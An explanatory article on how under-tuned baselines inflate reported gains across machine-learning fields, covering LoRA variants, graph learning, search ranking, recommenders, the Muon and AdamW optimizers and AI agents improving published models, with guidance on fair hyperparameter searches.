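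Some variants also have aims other than higher accuracy. MiLoRA is meant to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. PiSSA can reduce the errors caused by quantization, which saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. Meng and colleagues quantized only the frozen part of the weights and kept A and B at full precision. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the error by 19.4% on average compared with quantizing all the weights. The learning rate can't explain this result, because they measured the error before training.

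Researchers are still building on the earlier variants. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) extends LoRA-GA by using gradients from several training steps, and *ChainDoRA* (2026) modifies DoRA to train fewer weights. *ChainDoRA*, published months after the re-tests, still describes DoRA as an improvement over LoRA across language and vision-language tasks. Beating DoRA or LoRA-GA would not by itself show that a new variant beats well-tuned plain LoRA.

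## How common are under-tuned baselines in other fields?

Weak baseline scores are common in at least two other fields, graph learning and document search. In recommender systems, most of the neural methods that researchers could rerun lost to simpler, carefully tuned methods. Nobody has measured how often poor tuning alone was the cause, because the same studies also found poorly chosen baselines, faulty data splits and differences between programs.

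Published estimates count three different things. Some researchers count papers that don't explain how their authors chose hyperparameters. Others count papers that report a weaker baseline score than the method can reach. A few rerun the experiments and count how many conclusions reverse. These counts can differ widely because a team may tune its baseline well without reporting it, and a baseline score that is one point too low doesn't change the winner if the new method leads by three.

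Liao and colleagues found unequal tuning budgets in reviews of several more fields, including semi-supervised learning, graph networks and image generation. They deliberately collected papers that examine faulty evaluations, so their findings show how many fields have the problem but not how often it occurs in any of them.

### The graph-learning count

The largest count comes from graph learning, the field behind the graph-based text classifiers. By 15 October 2026, Ritzert had collected 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers. The 67.1% mentioned earlier is the share of papers with at least one score significantly below one already published for the same method. Of the individual results, 16.8% were this weak, or 24.8% when also compared with scores from later papers.

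To measure how much the weak scores matter, Ritzert calculated how far the better score moves a method towards the best known score on the dataset:

share of the gap closed = |better score − paper's score| / |best known score − paper's score|.

Suppose one paper reports a score of 80 for a baseline, another reports 84 for the same baseline, and the best score of any method is 86. The better baseline score closes 4 of the 6 points between 80 and 86, or 67% of the gap. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, the better baseline score closed at least half the gap. But the gap may be small, so closing half of it can mean a gain of only a tenth of a point.

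The share of such cases ranged from 26.2% on citation networks to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark. GCN, a simple graph network, has the best known score on one dataset in that benchmark, although the paper that introduced the benchmark reported a lower GCN score. In 2023, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues showed that such low scores had exaggerated the lead of newer graph transformers.

One language model screened titles and abstracts for papers on graph learning. Another found the tables with results for known datasets and copied each method's score and standard deviation. Ritzert checked the process by hand on ten papers. After he removed results already known to be incompatible, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the process had found only 63.9% of the results it should have. The missing results probably make the count of weak scores too low.

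The statistical test may make it too high. When both papers gave a standard deviation, Ritzert used Welch's t-test at the 5% level, which compares the difference between two averages with its estimated error:

t = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here x is a paper's average score, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of runs, which Ritzert assumed was four if a paper didn't report it. If only one paper reported a standard deviation, he checked whether the other paper's score lay outside the first one's 95% confidence interval. If neither paper reported one, he counted any difference as significant. About one paper in five still reports no standard deviations.

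Ritzert also did not correct for multiple comparisons. When two results are equally good, a two-sided test at the 5% level wrongly finds the paper's score too low 2.5% of the time. A paper with 20 independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40. The risk is higher if a method has many earlier scores, because only one of them has to be better. Chance therefore probably explains part of the 67.1%, but it is less likely to explain large gaps.

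Besides using different evaluation protocols, two papers may give different models the same name. Ritzert's process treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, and researchers disagree on which extras a GCN may include. Even when a baseline's score really is weak, the cause may be a programming error or an old copied result rather than poor tuning.

Unlike the count, one comparison comes close to showing how many conclusions would reverse. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small older dataset, every graph method scored below the best result from any paper for an MLP, a network that ignores the links in a graph. Some of those MLP scores appeared after the papers they beat, and the highest of many scores on a small dataset is partly luck.

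### LSTM language models

Several earlier re-tests had already raised the concern. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-tuned three types of network that predict the next word in a text: the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997; the recurrent highway network (RHN); and NAS, a design found by an automated search. The published scores for the RHN and NAS had been better than the LSTM's.

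The usual score for such models is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 60 has a perplexity of 60, so lower is better.

Melis and colleagues gave the three designs the same number of trainable weights. They then used an automated tool to tune the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the share of weights used for word vectors. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table compares their scores for models with 24 million weights to published scores for models with 24 to 28 million. Penn Treebank contains newspaper text, and Wikitext-2 contains Wikipedia articles.

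| Network | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, re-tuned | Wikitext-2, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, the LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points, NAS by 4.3 and RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think RHN improved least because its developers had already tuned it extensively while designing it. Some of the LSTM's improvement may come from changes to the network itself, such as extra connections between layers.

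The LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is less certain than its lead over RHN. Melis and colleagues consider a difference of 1.0 reliable, but they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as NAS. On Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM and NAS were 3.9 points apart. On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the LSTM and RHN were level.

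Copied settings also hurt results on Wikitext-2, where earlier researchers had used settings tuned on Penn Treebank. With such settings, the one-layer LSTM scored 76.3, compared with 65.9 after a search on Wikitext-2 itself.

Another carefully regularized LSTM, by Merity, Keskar and Socher, got similar scores the same year, with 57.3 on Penn Treebank and 65.8 on Wikitext-2. In his essay *Backing off towards simplicity*, from that year, Merity blamed neglected baselines partly on researchers' fear that a better baseline would make their contribution look smaller.

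### Document search

Search engine researchers were warned even earlier, in 2009, when Armstrong and colleagues surveyed a decade of papers on ranking documents. They found no evidence that the technology had improved and blamed much of this on weak baselines. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Jimmy Lin looked at two new papers on neural ranking and found the same fault.

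Lin used Robust04, a collection of news articles with about 250 search topics. The main score is average precision, which is the share of results so far that are relevant, measured at the position of each relevant document and then averaged. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

Lin tuned BM25 and RM3, two older search methods that don't use neural networks. BM25 scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for document length. RM3 adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. The grids had 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. The table gives average precision multiplied by 100.

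| Method | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best new neural method | 29.71 | 27.2 |
| Best older method in the paper | 28.65 | 25.0 |
| BM25, tuned by Lin | 25.26 | 25.28 |
| BM25 with RM3, best version tuned by Lin | 29.73 | 29.91 |

The first paper's lead of about 1.1 points disappeared, and the second paper's lead of 2.2 points became a deficit of 2.7. The first paper's method stayed slightly ahead on another measure, precision among the top 20 results.

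Tuning was only part of the reason. The first paper's RM3 baseline started from a different ranking method, which its researchers had tuned about as well as Lin did. The second paper had no RM3 baseline, and its neural method still beats Lin's tuned BM25 by 1.9 points, so reversing that result took a stronger type of baseline as well as better settings.

Lin claimed only that such cases exist. To find out how common they are, Yang, Lu and colleagues collected 109 papers with results on Robust04 (*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, 2019). In 36 of them (33%), the baseline scored below the median entry in the original 2004 competition. In 65 (60%), even the best new result scored below the RM3 baseline at its default settings. Some of these papers had aims other than better rankings, such as faster search. Still, the highest score in the collection dated from 2009.

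Yang and colleagues then combined each of five neural models with a well-tuned RM3 by taking a weighted average of their scores for each document, with weights chosen on validation data. Only one model, DRMM, brought a significant improvement. It raised average precision by 1.2 points, half the 2.4-point gain over BM25 that its original paper reported. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a later re-test with more neural models and entirely different code reached the same conclusion.

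These results concern neural models that predate BERT and were trained on little data. In 2019, a BERT-based system reached the highest average precision then known for a neural method on Robust04. By December, Lin had publicly recanted in *The neural hype, justified!*, citing the progress of the previous months, but that progress doesn't show that the older models beat well-tuned baselines.

### Recommender systems

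Researchers have gone furthest in checking whether better-tuned baselines reverse a paper's conclusions in the field of recommender systems. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* examined 18 neural recommenders from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. Only seven had code and data that allowed a rerun. The team compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, and tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset. Six of the seven neural recommenders often performed worse than the simple methods.

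The next table shows some of the results as percentages. Hit rate is the share of users for whom a hidden item appears near the top of the list, and recall is the share of a user's hidden items that the list contains. SLIM is a linear model that the team tuned for a few datasets.

| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural method's score | Best simple method | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate in top 5 | 80.7 | 82.3 | – |
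| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 30.8 | 33.3 | – |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 7.7 | 18.4 | – |
| NeuMF (NCF) | Pinterest, hit rate in top 10 | 87.2 | 87.4 | – |
| NeuMF (NCF) | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in top 10 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 25.5 |

Mult-VAE was the exception, beating the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but its advantage over SLIM depended on the measure. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE had higher recall, but SLIM matched or slightly beat it on a measure that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. A longer study by the same team, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural recommenders.

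Poor tuning explains only some of these reversals. The original papers did not include several of the simple methods. For SpectralCF, the problem was the data. On the training and test sets its developers had published, its recall was 50% higher than the best simple method's. But the test set contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would. With random splits, SpectralCF's recall in the top 20 was 18.4, slightly below the 18.5 achieved by a list of the most popular films.

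The problem continues in newer work. In *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) selected 13 recent papers on systems designed to infer what a user wants to do. They got the code for five of them running and tried 35 to 50 settings for most of the traditional methods. Each of the five models lost to at least one traditional method.

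The counts of six losses in seven cases and five in five cover only papers with working code. Of the 31 papers in the two studies, 11 proposed methods that often or always lost to simple methods, one proposed a method that clearly beat them, and nobody could test the other 19. The failure rate among those 19 could be higher or lower.

A re-test can also under-tune the new method. DGCF, one of the five systems, came with a single set of hyperparameters, which gave a recall of 13.3% on the Gowalla dataset. Settings from another team's search raised this to 17.3%, close to the published 17.9%. A simple graph-based method scored 18.3%, so DGCF still lost, but by 1.0 point instead of 5.0. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022), which compared recommenders after trying 20 to 50 settings for each, warns that some of its older baselines might improve further with more unusual settings.

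Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, tested how far unequal tuning could distort a ranking of models. They ran seven neural recommenders twice on each of three datasets, once after a search of 10 to 50 trials and once with settings picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one. For film ratings, the worst tuned model scored 0.100 and the best untuned one 0.071, on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Tuning raised Mult-DAE's score from 0.071 to 0.300.

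Any of the seven models could therefore have appeared to beat the other six if those were left untuned. But arbitrary settings are probably worse than what most researchers use for their baselines. Without tuning, all seven models did worse than a list of the most popular items on every dataset, which should make a careful researcher suspicious. The experiment therefore shows how large the effect can be, but doesn't measure its usual size.

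### Papers that do not report tuning

Shehzad and Jannach also read 21 papers on new recommenders from five leading conferences in 2022. Only two gave the search ranges, the search procedure and the best settings for every model on every dataset. Six gave no information about how the researchers tuned the baselines. About ten had working links to code, but none of that code included the baselines or the hyperparameter search. Shehzad and Jannach stress that the researchers may have tuned their baselines anyway, and admit similar gaps in their own earlier papers.

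Such gaps are common outside computer science too. Between January 2016 and October 2021, three leading political-science journals published 64 papers that used machine learning. In 49 of them (77%), the researchers did not report how they searched for hyperparameters, and in 36 they did not report the final values. Only 13 papers fully reported both. These figures cover the papers and their appendices but not the accompanying code, which may contain more detail.

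The 49 of 64 political-science papers aren't directly comparable to the 46 of 64 in the LoRA audit. The LoRA count is based on whether researchers had tuned the baseline, and the political-science count only on whether readers could find out about the search. Many political scientists also use machine learning as a tool and don't propose a new method, so their papers may have no baseline to tune.

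Missing details about tuning matter most when a paper compares models. One experiment tested four classifiers on tweets about election violence in Venezuela, with default settings and after tuning. A tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.479, and a tuned support vector machine had 0.465. The best score with default settings was 0.319, from a neural network. A researcher who tuned only the random forest would have reported that it beat the best untuned model by 0.160. Tuning only the support vector machine would have given that model a lead of 0.146, even though the two models were just 0.014 apart when both were tuned.

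## When does a lead survive careful tuning?

Some leads survive careful tuning, although they usually shrink. The best-studied examples involve new optimizers meant to replace Adam. One of these, Muon, still beats a well-tuned AdamW in most comparisons where both train on the same amount of data. Its lead is smaller than early papers claimed, though, and it doesn't always win when both train for the same amount of time. Tuning also isn't always enough to make a weak method competitive. AI agents have improved some published models far more than searching over the models' settings did.

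### How Muon differs from AdamW

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, is Adam with weight decay as a separate step. With the corrected averages m̂ and v̂ from the earlier formula, its update is

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw,

where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. AdamW treats every weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole tables of weights. It keeps a running average of the gradient, which singular value decomposition can split into parts of different sizes σ, as PiSSA does with the weights. Muon makes all these sizes roughly equal, so a few large parts can't dominate the update. Calculating the full decomposition every time would be slow, so Muon multiplies the table by itself in a way that changes each size σ to

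3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵.

After five rounds of this, sizes of 1 and 0.1 become about 0.70 and 0.71. The extra multiplications make each update slower than AdamW's. Two other optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, also use the table structure of the weights.

### AdamW after a proper search

Papers on new optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW in training language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

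For each optimizer, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. On the larger models, they searched only the settings whose best values had changed with model size or the amount of text. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted good values with a formula fitted to the smaller ones. They then measured

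speed-up = text AdamW needs to reach a loss / text the new optimizer needs to reach it.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For Muon and SOAP, the speed-up fell from 1.3 or 1.4 on the smallest models to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but didn't do better on ten test tasks, where it averaged 67.0 and AdamW 67.2.

Shared settings would have distorted these comparisons. For example, the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if another part of the setup is unusual. Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate when they compared it with their own optimizer, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best rate much lower than normal. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant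 speed-up from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

### Does Muon's lead shrink as models grow?

The fall to 1.1 may partly reflect poor settings for Muon. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, trained models of similar sizes and found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model and used scaling rules to adjust its settings for the larger ones. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared.

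At each update, weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of ηλ is roughly proportional to 1/width, where width is the length of the vectors inside the model. AdamW's best learning rate also falls as 1/width, so when the width doubles, halving η also halves ηλ, and λ can stay the same. Muon's best learning rate for most layers hardly depends on width, so its λ has to be halved by hand. A researcher who keeps λ fixed for both optimizers as width grows will therefore put Muon at a growing disadvantage.

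Wen and colleagues kept Muon's weight decay the same across model sizes because their search on smaller models suggested that only its learning rate needed adjusting. AdamW was also the only optimizer whose predicted settings they checked with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. Muon could therefore have been the under-tuned method in that comparison. Qiu and colleagues did not run a full search on their largest models either, but doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay gave no improvement for any of the four optimizers. The teams also used different batch sizes, so weight decay may not explain the whole disagreement.

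Small differences in loss matter a great deal here. If the loss L falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used, then

relative change in C ≈ −20 × relative change in L.

A 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computing power. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, changing only the warm-up and batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By this rule, that 1.1% drop corresponds to a difference of about 20% in computing power, so stopping the search early could have given a rival optimizer a noticeable lead.

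Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found different winners in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 GPU-hours. At 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which tries to reduce noise in the updates, performed best. Wen and colleagues, who had ranked Muon above MARS, attribute the difference mainly to batch size in the smaller experiments, where Semenov and colleagues used much smaller batches, and to learning rates in the larger ones. In both studies, several methods beat a tuned AdamW, but their ranking depended on the conditions.

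Later evidence from much larger models also favours Muon, though with less tuning. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. With 30 billion parameters and equal batch sizes, Muon beat AdamW by 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 2.9 on maths, but tied with it on coding. With 72 billion parameters and twice AdamW's batch size, Muon led by 4.5 points on coding but trailed by more than 3 on maths. The team rescaled Muon's updates to match the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both, without searching for the best rate for each. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect when models become wider.

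Muon has since become a baseline itself. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant that scales Muon's weight decay during training. On small models, searching the product ηλ equally carefully for plain Muon removed about 90% of the variant's advantage. The remaining share rose from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters grew eightfold, a trend that a re-test on only the smallest model would have missed.

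### Equal data and equal time

The comparisons above mostly measure training text or computing power and leave out the extra time Muon's updates take. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured that time as well. They trained two small language models and two image classifiers. They trained one classifier on equal numbers of images per category and the other on a set with 450 images in the most common category, falling to 4 in the rarest.

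They tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on each task, then trained the chosen ones with five random seeds. For each seed, both optimizers started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order, so chance differences from these sources largely cancelled out. The next table shows which optimizer had the lower validation loss, averaged over training, and how much data Muon processed per second.

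| Task | Equal data | Equal time | Muon's speed relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | Muon by 3.3% | AdamW by 7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | Muon by 4.5% | AdamW by 3.4% | 47% |
| Images, balanced | Muon by 17.0% | Muon by 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, unbalanced | Muon by 22.4% | Muon by 22.3% | 41% |

With equal data, Muon beat AdamW on all four tasks and had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. Its loss was lower by an average of 4.8% and 7.0% on the two language models and 11.5% and 26.0% on the two image classifiers. With equal time, AdamW won on language because it processed more than twice as much text as Muon.

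Muon's wins on images at equal time are probably partly due to overfitting. When AdamW finished its 100 passes through the balanced images, Muon had completed only about 34, yet Muon's validation loss was 39.7% lower. After Muon had also completed 100 passes, its test loss was only 11.5% lower than AdamW's. Muon's loss most likely rose during the later passes. AdamW may have overfit too, so stopping it early might have narrowed the gap at equal time. At equal data, Muon also classified 6.8 percentage points more of the balanced test images correctly.

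Easier tuning can't explain Muon's lead at equal data. Akhtar and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen configuration would fall short of the best of the 23 by an average of 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. For the best of five random configurations, the average shortfall was 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW, so a smaller search would have hurt Muon more.

The benchmark used models that were tiny by current standards, and all its timings come from one graphics processor and a basic version of Muon. Another team tested an 8-billion-parameter model and found a much smaller slowdown. Akhtar and colleagues also chose the settings using a single seed and runs a fifth as long as the final ones, so they could have missed settings that work better in long training.

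An image-generation experiment gives Muon some further support. *Muon-C* (2026) adapts Muon to convolutional networks and compares optimizers after trying ten learning rates for each, from 0.0001 to 0.001. It uses FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, Muon-C scored 3.42, a simpler use of Muon 3.54, and Adam 3.83. On small ImageNet pictures, Muon-C scored 12.02, the simpler version 13.24, and AdamW 13.53. But the simpler version did best there at 0.001, the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might improve its score and reduce Muon-C's 1.22-point lead.

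### When tuning cannot rescue a method

Defenders of a losing method can always argue that it needed better settings. Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested this argument on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of using a series of different layers like an ordinary transformer.

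With the standard settings, it had a loss of 2.40 after a short period of pretraining, compared with 2.182 for the plain transformer. The researchers tried 25 more configurations, changing the number of repetitions, the model's size and the learning-rate schedule, among other things. Only two beat the first result, and the best reached 2.265. That closed 62% of the gap:

(2.40 − 2.265) / (2.40 − 2.182) = 0.62.

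The successful configurations used a slightly larger model and two repetitions instead of 16, so they lacked much of what distinguishes the Universal Transformer. A wider search might have found a better configuration. The standard Universal Transformer also had only 84 million parameters, compared with 223 million for the plain transformer, though it needed almost four times as many operations.

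This was one case in a test of dozens of changes to the transformer, most of which brought no meaningful improvement. Fedus and colleagues tested almost all of them with the plain model's hyperparameters. They argue that a useful change should work without special settings. This rule can be unfair to a method that needs a different learning rate, as LoRA's variants do, but it makes the wins more convincing because the new methods got no extra tuning.

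SwiGLU and RMSNorm were among the changes that won under these conditions. SwiGLU replaces the simple nonlinear function inside each layer with a product of two terms, and it lowered the final pretraining loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm is a simpler way to keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. It lowered the loss from the same 1.838 to 1.821 and made training slightly faster. Both are now part of the Llama-type models that Semenov and colleagues used for their optimizer tests.

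### AI agents and already tuned models

AI agents can now try to improve a published model without human help. If the model is under-tuned, an agent may be able to improve it just by finding better settings. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agents' improvement comes from this kind of tuning. They gave four agents the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks, along with eight graphics processors and 12 hours. A separate agent scored the results on test data that the agent being tested could not see.

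Developers had already tuned ten of the 20 models, seven of them with a formal hyperparameter search. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement of any agent, 10.4% over the published results. Its median gain was 6.2% on the ten tuned models and 5.6% on the other ten, so its gains did not depend on finding untuned models.

On six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues also ran a restricted version of the same agent that could search only the settings available in the original code, and so could not change the network or the loss. The unrestricted agent's figures are averages of four runs, while the restricted agent has a single result per benchmark.

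| Benchmark | Had its developers tuned the published model? | Gain from settings only | Gain without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT, changing objects in the sky | yes | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval, DNA sequences | no tuning reported | 2.7% | 6.1% |
| TIDMAD, dark-matter signals | no tuning reported | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub, chemical mixtures | yes, by search | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench, images of Mars | yes, by search | 4.3% | 45.9% |
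| PFDelta, electricity grids | yes, by search | 4.6% | 47.9% |

The restricted agent did worse than the unrestricted one on all six benchmarks. It got almost half of the unrestricted agent's gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, whose models had fixed settings, but only about a tenth on the three benchmarks with a previous search. Those earlier searches may have already found most of the available improvement, although six benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

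A gain that tuning can't match can still come from existing techniques. On one Mars-Bench task, the published model, RetinaNet, was a poor choice. The agent replaced this 2017 object detector with Faster R-CNN, from 2015, and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. On PFDelta, the agent added a form of the benchmark's own error measure to the training loss. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the gains came from familiar engineering techniques.

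The starting point can still make an agent's work look much better than it is. Chen (2026), in *AutoTuneBench*, measured agents that speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. One kernel ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version from which the search had actually started. Speed-ups multiply, so the reported figure splits into

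10.6 = 2.03 × 5.2.

The factor of 5.2 is the difference between the two baselines and owes nothing to the search.

A new method's lead can be very small when the baseline is fair. On the 100 kernel tasks in Level 1 of the KernelBench benchmark, an agent produced a correct program for 51%, with a median speed-up of 1.0001 times over standard PyTorch. In another test, random changes to the code produced a kernel that ran in 2.47 milliseconds, about the same as the language model's best at 2.48. The language model produced usable versions more often, in 11 to 14 of 20 attempts compared with 3 for random changes. A fair baseline also has to run on the same machine as the new method. One configuration of a program that serves language models was 1.174 times as fast as its baseline on one computer but 1.0049 times as fast on another with the same hardware.

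### What the surviving leads have in common

Most of the surviving leads came from something that better settings could not give the baseline. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, optimizers that use the matrix structure of the weights were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 520 million parameters, while those that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times. Similarly, the new examples from GPT-3.5 that still helped a well-trained BERT gave it information that its original training set lacked. But a substantial change to the method does not guarantee that a lead will survive tuning, as the Universal Transformer's results show.

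A lead that holds across many models and datasets may still result from poor tuning, because every comparison can repeat the same unsuitable setting. PiSSA beat plain LoRA across several models and ranks, but its lead disappeared when each method had its own learning rate.

In the optimizer studies, how a paper tuned its baseline was a better guide to whether its lead would survive. The original SOAP paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW separately, and it claimed a 1.4-fold speed-up. Of the published claims that Wen and colleagues examined, this one came closest to their own measurements.

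## How should a comparison be tuned, and how can a reader check one?

Researchers should search each method's hyperparameters over a range that suits it, give every method the same search budget and report it, and choose the final values on validation data. Readers usually can't repeat the search, but they can look for signs that the baseline's search was weak. These include a baseline score lower than other papers report, a best hyperparameter value at the edge of the search range, and far fewer trials for the baseline than for the new method. None of these signs proves that better tuning would change the result.

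### Setting the search ranges

Each method needs its own range for each hyperparameter, because a shared range can exclude good values for one of the methods. Published settings are a good place to start, with some room on both sides. For example, Fregonara and colleagues searched learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 for eight pretrained language models, but the published rate for one of them, ELECTRA-small, is 3e-4. They kept the upper limit low because the larger models can fail to train at higher rates. A separate range for ELECTRA-small would have let them include its published rate without raising the limit for the larger models.

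A range can also be too wide for the budget. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned AdamW on eight tasks using two ranges. The narrow range covered learning rates from 2e-4 to 5e-3. The wide range covered 5e-6 to 2e-2 and allowed more values for weight decay and momentum. They trained 100 configurations from each range, then simulated 20-trial searches by repeatedly drawing 20 of the results at random. The table shows the median across searches of the best validation result for five of the tasks.

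| Task | Measure | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50 | error | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Images, vision transformer | error | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech, Conformer | word error rate | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | word error rate | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

The narrow range did better on all eight tasks, even though the wide range contains all of it. Only about a tenth of the points in the wide range have both a learning rate and a weight decay within the narrow limits, so a 20-trial search of the wide range tries about two such points. The wide range would do at least as well given a large enough budget, but with 20 trials, a researcher could give a new method a lead of a point or more just by searching the baseline over too wide a range. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat the search range as part of the method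 under comparison.

If the best value is at the edge of its range, the researcher should widen the range on that side and search again. In Fregonara and colleagues' searches, the best learning rates clustered around 3e-5 to 5e-5, well inside the range, but the best numbers of epochs clustered at the maximum of ten. They kept that limit because they were comparing two ways of choosing settings for the same models, and longer training would help both. A researcher who compares two models can't assume this, since one model may need more epochs than the other.

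### Fixing the budget and the goal

Researchers should set the tuning budget before they start, and count any trials they add after widening a hyperparameter's range. Otherwise it is tempting to stop as soon as the new method is ahead.

Researchers also need to tune every method for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 twice, once for runs of 186,666 updates and once for runs of 233,333. The median error was 22.7% for the shorter runs and 22.6% for the longer ones, a smaller difference than the variation between seeds. A researcher who wants the lowest possible error has no reason to look for the shortest run that works. If someone compared that researcher's long run with a short run tuned for speed, the short run would appear to show a 25% faster method, even though both runs used AdamW.

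### Choosing a setting and running it again

After the search, the researcher picks the configuration with the best validation score. Part of that score is luck, so the researcher should then retrain the configuration with several new seeds and report the average and standard deviation on the test set. The average should not include the original run from the search.

A search can also select a configuration because of a lucky run. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) guarded against this by trying 200 configurations for each optimizer, retraining the best three with five seeds each, and only then choosing one.

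Measuring how much a result depended on which configurations the search happened to try requires repeating the whole search, not just retraining with new seeds. The rules of AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms introduced by Dahl and colleagues, call for five separate searches of 20 trials each and use the median result. Each search selects the trial that reaches a target validation score fastest, and the search's result is the time that trial took to reach a separate target on the test set. This takes 100 training runs per task, so it is practical only for fairly small models.

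### What to report

Dodge and colleagues published a checklist of what papers should report when they involve a hyperparameter search. It includes the search ranges, the best settings, the number of trials, how the researchers chose among them, a tuning curve or similar summary, running times, and the validation score for each test score. Other researchers can check their own copy of a model against the validation score without using the test set. In the random sample of 50 EMNLP papers, only 24% reported validation scores and 14% reported the search method. No paper covered the whole checklist.

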